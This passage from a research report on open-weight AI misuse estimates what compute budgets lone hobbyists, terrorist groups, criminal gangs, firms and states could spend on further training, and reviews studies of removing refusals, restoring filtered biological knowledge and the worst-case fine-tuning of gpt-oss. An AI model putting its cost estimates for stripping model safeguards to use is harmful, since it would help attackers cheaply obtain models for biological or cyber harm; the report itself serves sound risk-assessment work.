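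Most gangs are much smaller. The median ransom in 2025 was nearly $60,000, even after rising 368% in a year, so a typical gang would need several successful attacks to pay for $100,000 of compute.

A gang that can afford to train a model may still have better uses for the money. Many gangs buy access to company networks from specialists called initial access brokers. Traceable payments to these brokers total about $14 million, or under 2% of ransomware income, according to Chainalysis figures cited by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Record also cites the security firm Darkweb IQ's estimate that the average price of access to one victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. At that price, $1 million buys access to almost 2,300 victims. A gang would have to expect a large return from a specially trained model to spend the money on training instead, especially when it can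 download a capable general model for free.

Cryptocurrency thieves can earn more from a single attack. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, reports Chainalysis' estimate that thieves stole over $3.4 billion in 2025. North Korea took about 59% of it, and others took the remaining $1.4 billion or so. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High as Losses Fall* (2026) attributes 66% of losses in the first half of 2026, about $643 million, to North Korea, and the other $330 million or so to other thieves. A small team that steals $20 million and has no affiliates to pay could spend several million dollars on compute, though it might prefer to keep the money.

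Laundering takes a share of this money but probably doesn't stop criminals from spending the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, again by Chainalysis' estimate. That is about a hundred times the year's ransomware payments, which suggests that some criminal organisations, such as large fraud operations, have much more money than ransomware gangs. They could spend more than $10 million on a model if they wanted one badly enough.

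### Terrorist groups

Terrorist attacks are usually cheap. Zhang's main source is a 2015 study by the Norwegian researcher Emilie Oftedal of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all of them cost under $50,000 by Zhang's tiers. The September 11 attacks, which were unusually expensive and ambitious, cost about $900,000 in today's money. RAND's scale similarly places "well-resourced terrorist organizations" at the level with a budget of up to $1 million.

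These figures show what attackers spent on knives, explosives, travel and flying lessons, but the attackers may have had more money than they spent. A group that decided to train a model would also have chosen a more expensive plan than most terrorists do, and might raise more money for it. The historical budgets are therefore better evidence of what terrorists usually spend than of the most they could spend.

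The main counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that produced the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its whole weapons programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, more than 75 times as much as the September 11 attacks. Aum shows that a wealthy group with scientifically trained members can spend tens of millions of dollars on a technical project over several years. But a similar group today would still need laboratories and materials as well as a model. If it had the same budget and spent a tenth of it on compute, it would spend about $7 million.

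Groups that control territory are another possible exception. Islamic State collected taxes and sold oil when it held large parts of Iraq and Syria, and a similar group could probably afford several million dollars of compute. But it would also have an army and a population to pay for, and it would have trouble finding anyone willing to sell it chips.

Terrorists could in theory make up for a small budget by training for longer on fewer chips, but their plots rarely last long enough. Zhang cites data on 272 terrorism cases in the United States, 98% of which ended within three years, including preparation. The whole plot has to fit into that time, and training the model would be only the first part.

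### Firms

This section includes companies because some serve as cover for threat actors, some sell tools for attacks, and many train models that other people could misuse. Companies are not usually threat actors themselves.

A state or criminal group can set up a front company to get a bank account, a plausible reason to rent thousands of GPUs, and staff who may not know whom they work for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list front operations among the methods attackers could use to steal AI companies' secrets, and the same kind of company could train a model. It would make its backer's money easier to spend but wouldn't add to it.

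Commercial spyware makers develop and sell hacking tools, mostly to governments. The best known is the Israeli company NSO Group, whose Pegasus software governments have used against journalists and dissidents. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for one previously unknown flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code. A firm that pays such prices could treat spending a few million dollars on training a model as normal product development.

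The most common case may be a legitimate firm that improves an open-weight model for its own business and then loses control of the result. Cursor, which sells AI software for programmers, has shown that a firm can afford large-scale additional training. A company might do the same for security testing or drug discovery and publish the weights, or an employee might leak them. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A criminal who gets such a model benefits from training the firm paid for.

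### States

Large states can easily afford added training. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training its people, according to RAND. RAND also judges that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year at its fourth level, which allows up to $10 million per operation. Each power could therefore spend as much as $1 billion a year on routine operations, not counting top-priority projects.

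North Korea is much poorer, but it gets income from stealing cryptocurrency. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) reports that hackers stole $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to 22% of North Korea's 2025 GDP. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) also traces the theft to North Korea. The country denies this, according to the Argentine business site iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026).

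TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts North Korea's crypto thefts since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026. The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say* quotes a researcher who puts the minimum total at roughly $13.5 billion.

This income is very uneven. North Korean hackers took only $643 million in the first half of 2026, most of it in two attacks in April. The thefts from Binance and another exchange, Bitget ($387 million), account for almost all the rest of the year's total. A government can't plan a long research programme around windfalls like these, although one would pay for a large training run.

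Much of the stolen money will also never reach a research budget. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that about $2.8 billion of the Binance money is frozen, which leaves roughly $3.6 billion. The hackers launder their takings through Chinese organised crime groups, which presumably charge a fee. The main competing use is North Korea's banned weapons programme, and the Straits Times suggests that TraderTraitor's thefts could be funding nearly half of it.

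Training would still need only a small share of the $3.6 billion, 1 per cent of which is $36 million. North Korea also allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, according to a figure RAND quotes, and has earned an estimated $22 billion since 2022 from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Its leaders could probably find $100 million to train a model if they wanted to. Iran and Russia have much larger economies and could find the money more easily.

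### Access to chips

Sanctions and export controls limit North Korea, Iran and Russia more than money does. United Nations sanctions ban exports of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea. The United States has long banned most trade with Iran, and since 2022 it and its allies have restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia. Smugglers can still move chips through third countries because chips are small and valuable, but smuggling becomes harder as the quantity grows. For example, $100 million buys 2,500 H100s at $40,000 each, which would fill more than 300 servers and draw about 1.75 megawatts for the chips alone. Smugglers charge more than the list price, and the buyer also needs networking equipment, cooling and engineers who can keep the cluster running.

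Renting chips abroad is probably easier. North Koreans already use false identities to get jobs at technology companies in the United States and elsewhere, and have run "laptop farms" there. People with this experience could open accounts with cloud providers, or set up a front company to do so. Scale is again the problem, because $100 million would rent 5,700 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour. Few companies could supply that many, and they would want to know something about the customer.

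Russia has large technology companies that bought AI chips before 2022 and have trained their own language models. It also has many businesses and trading partners that could disguise chip purchases. Iran has good engineers and a long history of evading sanctions, but less hardware than Russia. North Korea probably has the least hardware and depends most on foreign intermediaries. No reliable public count of AI chips exists for any of the three countries.

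US export controls have kept the best chips from Chinese buyers since 2022, but DeepSeek still pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Chinese companies have developed most of the leading open-weight models released since then, so China has enough chips for training on this scale, and it also makes its own. Export controls may raise China's costs and slow its largest projects, but they are unlikely to stop its government from further training an open-weight model. The United States has the most chips of any country, and other wealthy states can generally buy or rent what they need.

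Non-state actors depend mainly on rented chips. Zhang's infrastructure scale distinguishes compute that an actor controls directly from compute that belongs to someone else, who can withdraw it. Cloud providers check customers' payment details and may ask large customers about their identity and intended use. These checks vary, and smaller providers may ask for less. A customer who wants eight chips for a week looks like thousands of others. Spending $1 million in three months means renting about 230 chips. Spending $10 million means renting about 2,300, an order that most providers' sales staff would notice. A careful criminal could spread the work over several accounts, but chips in different data centres are harder to use for a single run because the links between them are slower.

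Criminals also break into other people's cloud accounts and use the computing capacity, often to mine cryptocurrency. Mining suits stolen capacity because it can continue on other machines when one account is closed. But a large training run needs many connected chips for days or weeks, and the account's owner would soon notice the bill. Stolen capacity is therefore unlikely to replace a large compute budget, though it could supplement a small one.

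### Budget ranges by actor tier

The ranges below show what an actor could spend on compute for one training project, after wages and other costs. They are rounded judgements, and each covers a typical member of its tier that has made training a priority. Sanctioned states have their own row because access to chips limits them more than money does.

| Actor tier | Compute budget | Reason |
|---|---|---|
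| Lone hobbyist | $1,000 to $10,000 | RAND's budgets for an amateur and for a lone professional |
| Hobbyist community | $10,000 to $100,000 | Contributions of $50 each from 200 to 2,000 people |
| Terrorist group | $10,000 to $1 million | Most European plots cost under $50,000, and the September 11 attacks about $900,000 |
| Criminal group | $100,000 to $10 million | The lower figure is about two median ransoms, and the upper one is about half of what a leading gang might keep after paying affiliates |
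| Well-funded firm | $1 million to $100 million | From a modest product development budget to the price of 2,500 H100s |
| Sanctioned state | $10 million to $100 million | From RAND's budget for a standard state operation to the cost of renting 5,700 chips for a year, which would be hard to hide |
| Large state | $100 million to $1 billion | The lower figure would buy a cluster larger than DeepSeek-V3's, and the upper one is RAND's budget for a top-priority operation |

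Some actors will fall outside their range. A modern Aum Shinrikyo could spend as much on compute as a leading ransomware gang. Russia could exceed $100 million if its government took over chips its companies already own, and the United States or China could spend well over $1 billion on a project it considered vital. The upper limit for sanctioned states is the least certain figure because it depends on how many chips they could rent or smuggle undetected, and there is no public record of chips obtained that way.

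## What fraction of pretraining compute each budget buys

A budget of $1 million buys about 16% as much compute as DeepSeek used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, but only 1.4% as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. These percentages assume that the actor pays $2 an hour for each chip and gets 30% of its peak speed. Chips generally cost more than that in late 2026, and some kinds of training use them much less efficiently, so most actors would get less for their money.

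### Converting dollars to FLOP

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, estimate what three AI companies spent on training their released models. They convert compute into money as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

This is the hardware formula for training compute, turned round to give GPU-hours and multiplied by their hourly price.

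The compute estimates assume that an H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and costs $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. They also assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and fine-tuning, which is lower than Epoch AI's usual 30–50% to allow for the H800's slower data transfer.

Utilisation is lower still in RL, because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which uses them less efficiently than training does. The article puts RL utilisation at 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix's range is only about a third of the middle of the main text's.

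To find out what a budget buys, the same formula works in reverse. With $1 million, a price of $2 an hour and a utilisation of 30%:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2 = 500,000 GPU-hours

500,000 × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time

1.8 × 10⁹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP

A $1 million budget buys 1.4% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and 16% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). If spent on continued pretraining, it would cover about 220 billion tokens on Llama or 2.4 trillion on V3.

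The result is sensitive to GPU price and utilisation. At $3 per GPU-hour and 15% utilisation, the least favourable end of Denain and Wu's ranges, $1 million buys 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5.4% of V3's pretraining compute. At $1.50 and 35%, the most favourable end, it buys 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 25%. A utilisation of 30% is slightly below the 35% that both Meta and DeepSeek achieved, and a less experienced team would probably do worse.

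### Rental prices in late 2026

DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour looked reasonable in 2024 but was low by late 2026. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. All types of chips rented on demand, without a long contract, had sold out.

Prices kept rising after that. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind either number, but other evidence supports the lower one. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* quotes an executive at Neysa, an Indian cloud provider, saying that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts face increases of 50–70%. Increases of that size would raise SemiAnalysis'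 October 2025 price to $2.55–2.89 an hour.

Individual quotes vary much more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid capacity. S&P Global Energy, which now publishes daily GPU rental prices, notes that they depend on the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract. An actor who has to hide their identity may be unable to choose the cheapest combination.

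Rents for newer chips have risen faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the H100's rental price rose 35% between January and late October 2026, while the price of the H200, a version with more memory, rose 160% and that of the newer B200 rose 120%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which collected advertised prices from 75 providers, shows the same pattern. The median price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include the H100 and some cheaper models, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

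Newer chips don't make training cheaper at these prices. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, about 2.6 times the H100's $2.74, but its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is only about 2.3 times as high. The B300's main advantage for a threat actor is its larger memory, which reduces the number of chips a very large model needs.

The B300's price was already falling by then. It had been $7.72 at the end of October, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The price fell after new US restrictions on Chinese firms' access to advanced chips left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare capacity. The lower price is of little help to actors who can't rent the chips because of those restrictions.

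NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese report that draws on The Information, cites a steeper fall described by an executive at one AI company, who said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% within weeks. But few threat actors would sign a multi-year lease, and the on-demand price of a B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November before rebounding slightly.

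Running a model has meanwhile become cheaper. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents and AI token prices moved in opposite directions during the year, and Mint describes token prices falling as rents rose. An actor therefore had more reason in 2026 than in 2025 to use an existing model more heavily instead of training one.

### The compute ratio for each budget

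The table below uses the same $2 hourly price and 30% utilisation as the worked example. At $2.74 an hour, every percentage would be about a quarter lower.

| Compute budget | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.0014% | 0.016% | 0.0092% | 0.0057% |
| $50,000 | 0.070% | 0.81% | 0.46% | 0.28% |
| $1 million | 1.4% | 16% | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| $10 million | 14% | 160% | 92% | 57% |
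| $1 billion | 1,400% | 16,000% | 9,200% | 5,700% |

The ratios for V4-Pro are upper limits because its pretraining figure is a minimum. The ratios for Kimi K2.5 are the least certain. Given Epoch AI's tenfold margin of error, $1 million might buy between 0.9% and 92% of its pretraining compute.

A budget of $1,000 pays for training DeepSeek-V3 on 2.4 billion tokens, or about 1.8 billion words. That is 0.016% of the original pretraining run, but far more text than most fine-tuning projects use.

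The next table gives the budget an actor would need to reach a given ratio.

| Compute ratio | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $710,000 | $62,000 | $110,000 | $180,000 |
| 10% | $7.1 million | $620,000 | $1.1 million | $1.8 million |
| 100% | $71 million | $6.2 million | $11 million | $18 million |

The $6.2 million for DeepSeek-V3 is slightly more than DeepSeek's own $5.3 million for pretraining, because DeepSeek achieved higher utilisation. Like DeepSeek's figure, the bottom row covers only one successful run.

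### Where each actor tier falls

Applying the same conversion to each tier's budget range gives the following ratios.

| Actor tier | Compute budget | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.0014–0.014% | 0.016–0.16% | 0.0092–0.092% | 0.0057–0.057% |
| Hobbyist community | $10,000 to $100,000 | 0.014–0.14% | 0.16–1.6% | 0.092–0.92% | 0.057–0.57% |
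| Terrorist group | $10,000 to $1 million | 0.014–1.4% | 0.16–16% | 0.092–9.2% | 0.057–5.7% |
| Criminal group | $100,000 to $10 million | 0.14–14% | 1.6–160% | 0.92–92% | 0.57–57% |
| Well-funded firm | $1 million to $100 million | 1.4–140% | 16–1,600% | 9.2–920% | 5.7–570% |
| Sanctioned state | $10 million to $100 million | 14–140% | 160–1,600% | 92–920% | 57–570% |
| Large state | $100 million to $1 billion | 140–1,400% | 1,600–16,000% | 920–9,200% | 570–5,700% |

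Lone hobbyists can buy less than 1% of the pretraining compute of any of the four models, and switching to a small model doesn't necessarily change this. With $10,000, a hobbyist reaches 1% only on models that took less than 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, and even Llama 3.1 8B took more. A community that raises $100,000 can pass 1% on DeepSeek-V3 but not on the other three.

Budgets in the terrorist tier fall on both sides of the 1% line. A group with $50,000, which is more than nearly all the European plots in Zhang's data cost, could buy 0.81% of V3's pretraining compute. A group with $900,000, the cost of the September 11 attacks, could buy about 15% of V3's and 5% of V4-Pro's. A modern Aum Shinrikyo that spent $7 million on compute could buy more than V3's entire pretraining run used.

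Criminal groups cover the widest range relative to the two dividing lines. A small gang with $100,000 could buy close to 1% of the pretraining compute of the newer models, while a leading group with $5 million could buy 81% of V3's and 28% of V4-Pro's. Well-funded firms start well inside the middle range, and those with $20 million or more could match the pretraining compute of any of the three newer models. The same is true of sanctioned states that can get the chips. Large states could buy more than the full pretraining compute of each of the four models, including Llama.

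### Testing the assumptions

All these placements depend on favourable assumptions. A price of $4 an hour, which is realistic for a small customer renting on demand, is double the one used here and would halve every ratio. Amazon's prepaid rate would be higher still.

Spending half the budget on data and staff also halves the ratio. The tier budgets already exclude wages and other costs, so this test covers the case where too little was set aside for them.

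Failed runs have a similar effect. If an actor has one failure for every success and both take equally long, half the compute is wasted. AI companies spend a larger share than that on work other than final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Someone who adapts an existing model with published methods can skip much of this, so one failure per success is a reasonable assumption for a competent team.

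RL's low utilisation can reduce the ratio further. The table below uses 10% utilisation, from the middle of the range in Denain and Wu's main text, and 3%, from the middle of the range in their appendix.

| Assumptions | $1 million, DeepSeek-V3 | $1 million, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $10 million, DeepSeek-V3 | $10 million, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 16% | 5.7% | 160% | 57% |
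| Price doubled, or half the budget on data and staff, or half the compute lost to failed runs | 8.1% | 2.8% | 81% | 28% |
| RL at 10% utilisation | 5.4% | 1.9% | 54% | 19% |
| RL at 3% utilisation | 1.6% | 0.57% | 16% | 5.7% |
| All four changes, RL at 10% | 0.67% | 0.24% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| All four changes, RL at 3% | 0.20% | 0.071% | 2.0% | 0.71% |

The lone hobbyist's placement is the most secure, because all of these changes lower the ratio further and more favourable assumptions don't alter the placement. With Vast.ai's price of $1.49, a utilisation of 35% and the 8-bit peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Denain and Wu use, $10,000 would buy only 0.39% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, and a hobbyist would need free access to someone else's cluster to reach 1%.

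At the other extreme, a large state that spends $1 billion can still buy more than 100% of the pretraining compute of each of the three newer models after all four changes, with RL at 10%. At $100 million, the share falls to between 24% and 67%. Together, the four changes understate the compute available to most large states, which can use chips they already own instead of renting.

It is much less certain that a leading criminal group could match DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. With $10 million, any single change in the table leaves the group able to buy less than 100% of V3's pretraining compute. However, it can still buy more than 1% of the pretraining compute for both DeepSeek models in every case except the harshest one for V4-Pro. Leading groups therefore belong in the middle range. A group with $100,000 drops below 1% for V3 if the price doubles.

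Terrorist groups with $1 million are the hardest to classify. Their budget still buys more than 1% of V3's pretraining compute under any single change, and more than 1% of V4-Pro's under any except RL at 3% utilisation. When all the changes apply, it buys less than 1% for both models. For firms and sanctioned states, $100 million still buys more than 100% of the newer models' pretraining compute after any one of the three halvings or with RL at 10% utilisation. With all four changes, and RL at 10%, it buys 24–67%, as it does for the large state with the same budget.

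A dollar spent on RL could improve a particular skill more than a dollar spent on continued pretraining, even though it buys fewer operations because of RL's low utilisation. The ratio counts only operations, so a lower ratio for RL doesn't necessarily mean the model learns less.

The ratio doesn't count the compute behind a stronger model's outputs when those outputs are used for training. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. The ratio also omits money spent on data, such as expert-written examples, which can improve a model without adding any FLOP.

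### The hardware floor

An actor that can afford the GPU-hours may still be unable to train a very large model. Ordinary training keeps the whole model in memory at once, so it needs a minimum number of chips, however long the actor is willing to wait.

Running a model takes much less memory than training it. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction of the next adjustment), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that control the size of each step. Training the same model this way therefore takes about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s.

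| Model | Total parameters | H100s to hold the weights in 8-bit form | H100s to update every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 6 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 9 | 135 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 13 | 200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 20 | 320 |

These are minimum figures because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing and for intermediate results, and because providers usually rent H100s in servers of eight. Storing the running averages less precisely would reduce the number of chips needed. Moving some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory would too, though this would slow training. Fewer chips would also be needed if each had more memory. For example, 56 B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, have as much memory as 200 H100s.

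At $2 per GPU-hour, the minimum of 200 H100s costs $9,600 a day, which a hobbyist community could afford. Getting 200 connected chips at the same time is harder. Early in 2026, even legitimate companies struggled to find chips. It was probably easier by late November, since NOWnews describes a GPU-contract trading event where 59% of participants were sellers and only 23% were buyers. An actor would still need engineers who can split a model across 25 servers and keep the run going when one fails.

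Training only a small set of added parameters avoids most of this. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices placed alongside them. If these matrices contain a billion parameters, they need 16 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. The fixed weights of a trillion-parameter model still take up a terabyte in 8-bit form, so two servers of eight H100s are about the minimum. With 4-bit numbers, which are less precise, one server may be enough. LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic because it doesn't calculate an adjustment for every original weight.

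A single server of eight H100s running for a year at 30% utilisation provides 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.3% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, and would cost about $140,000 to rent. LoRA therefore lets people with small budgets train very large models, but it doesn't let them use much more than 1% of the pretraining compute.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors because of the hardware and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai published the framework jointly in November. Z.ai develops open-weight models, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The framework gives no chip counts.

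The argument is strongest for training that updates every weight, which needs hundreds of chips and a skilled team. It is weaker for LoRA, since Tse and colleagues themselves describe a class of "skilled developers" who use it on a single server. Running the model is a more lasting obstacle for people with little money, because sixteen H100s cost about $23,000 a month at $2 per chip-hour. But an actor who needs the model for only a few days can rent the chips for just that long.

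The hardware floor also applies only to whoever does the training. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team or well-resourced actor can remove a model's safeguards and release the modified model for ordinary users to download. Those users do no training, so their compute ratio is zero, and they need only enough hardware to run the model.

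## What added training has achieved, from none to several times pretraining

Added training has greatly improved reasoning and programming with as little as a few percent of the pretraining compute. It has done much less to restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the pretraining data, although the main experiment on this stopped at 0.055%. At the high end, the software company Cursor used more than five times a base model's pretraining compute to train it on programming alone, and the resulting model came close to the best coding models. These cases differ in their starting models, data and tests, so they don't show a single trend of improvement with compute.

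### No added training

Some harmful uses need no added training. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper by a RAND researcher, estimates the computing power needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with open models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri based the size of each campaign on a real case, such as the automated disinformation around the Brexit vote, and split each campaign into tasks such as writing a post or generating speech. Puri then measured each task on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, and repeated the calculation under many assumptions about factors such as message length and image size.

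Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, which together sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars, provided more compute than the highest estimate for any campaign.

The simulation shows the cost of producing the material, but not whether it would fool anybody. Puri concedes that models of this size are not yet fully proven to be good enough, but cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The models are also improving quickly, and among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach one benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year.

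The ratio of added training compute to pretraining compute is zero here, so a ceiling on added training would not protect anyone from these campaigns. A ceiling could only matter for aims that the downloaded model cannot already serve.

### Restoring filtered knowledge at 0.055%

Dangerous biology is the usual example of such an aim. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned this material could learn it later with little added training. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one using the full dataset and the others using data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter deleted 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining stage. Many of these were probably harmless, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.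 The models trained on filtered data did about as well on unrelated subjects as the one trained on the full dataset.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. Dividing the new tokens by the original ones gives the compute ratio:

r = 305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The training took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 to rent. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered baseline. By comparison, safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered-out knowledge either.

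The test is limited because it uses multiple-choice questions about facts as a proxy for the ability to do harm. The original questions were easy to game (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so O'Brien and colleagues removed those that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The models tested were small and deliberately not competitive with others of their size.

A bigger problem for the ceiling hypothesis is that the researchers put back very little text. If the deleted documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set had only about 150 million distinct tokens, which the models saw twice. The result therefore fits both the view that missing knowledge is expensive to replace and the view that the training was too short. The experiment did not test r = 1%, which would take 18 times as many tokens on this model and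 still cost only about $2,000.

For DeepSeek-V3, a ratio of 0.055% is about 8 billion tokens and $3,400 of compute. A lone hobbyist could afford that, so a gap that closes at this ratio would not hold back any better-funded tier of actor.

The filtered models could also answer well about information they had never learned when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made this harder, but no defence they tried held when they combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

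### DeepSeek's reasoning models

Added training achieves much more per FLOP when the base model already has the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek made R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, by further training V3's base model. The company later reported that this took about 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at its usual rate of $2 an hour. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, so R1's added training used 5.5% as much chip time. If reinforcement learning ran at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 35%, the ratio of added training to pretraining in FLOP (r) was about 1.6%.

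About two thirds of those hours went into R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by RL alone. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. This could still be consistent with a ceiling, because the base model already solved about one problem in six, which gave RL successes to reinforce. But anyone judging V3's base model by its initial score would have badly underestimated what it could do after $294,000 of added training.

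DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, had more added training. DeepSeek first trained V3 on about 840 billion more tokens to make V3.1, then used another 944 billion to introduce a form of attention that needs less compute. The added tokens equal 12% of V3's original 14.8 trillion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which would put the cost at about $640,000. DeepSeek also said it spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on the later stages, including RL, so the added training totals at least 22% of pretraining. By the company's account, V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

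More than a quarter of that 22% went on the new attention method, which was meant to reduce the compute needed to process long texts while leaving the model's abilities roughly unchanged. A compute ratio therefore measures how much training someone did, but not how much of it was meant to add capability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to stop refusing requests, then used RL to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with good engineers, specialist data and a compute budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but without the means to pretrain a similar model.

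OpenAI doesn't say what it spent on the experiment, so outsiders can't calculate its compute ratio. If OpenAI had spent $1 million on RL at $2 an hour and 10% utilisation, the ratio would have been between 4% and 16%. The range is wide because gpt-oss-120b's pretraining compute is uncertain by more than a factor of four. The real ratio may be much lower, since the cybersecurity training used only 264 practice challenges.

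In biology, the tuned model improved substantially on many tests. Part of the gain came from removing refusals, which had given the released model a score of zero on one test, and part came from training the model to search the web. The tuned model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

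The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack requires a long sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The tuned model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, in that it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues found this unsurprising, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL in general tool use.

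This helps to explain why R1 gained so much more. V3's base model had received no reasoning RL, so the first round could improve it a lot. An attacker who starts with a finished reasoning model such as gpt-oss is adding to RL the developer has already done, and that RL has already produced the easiest gains.

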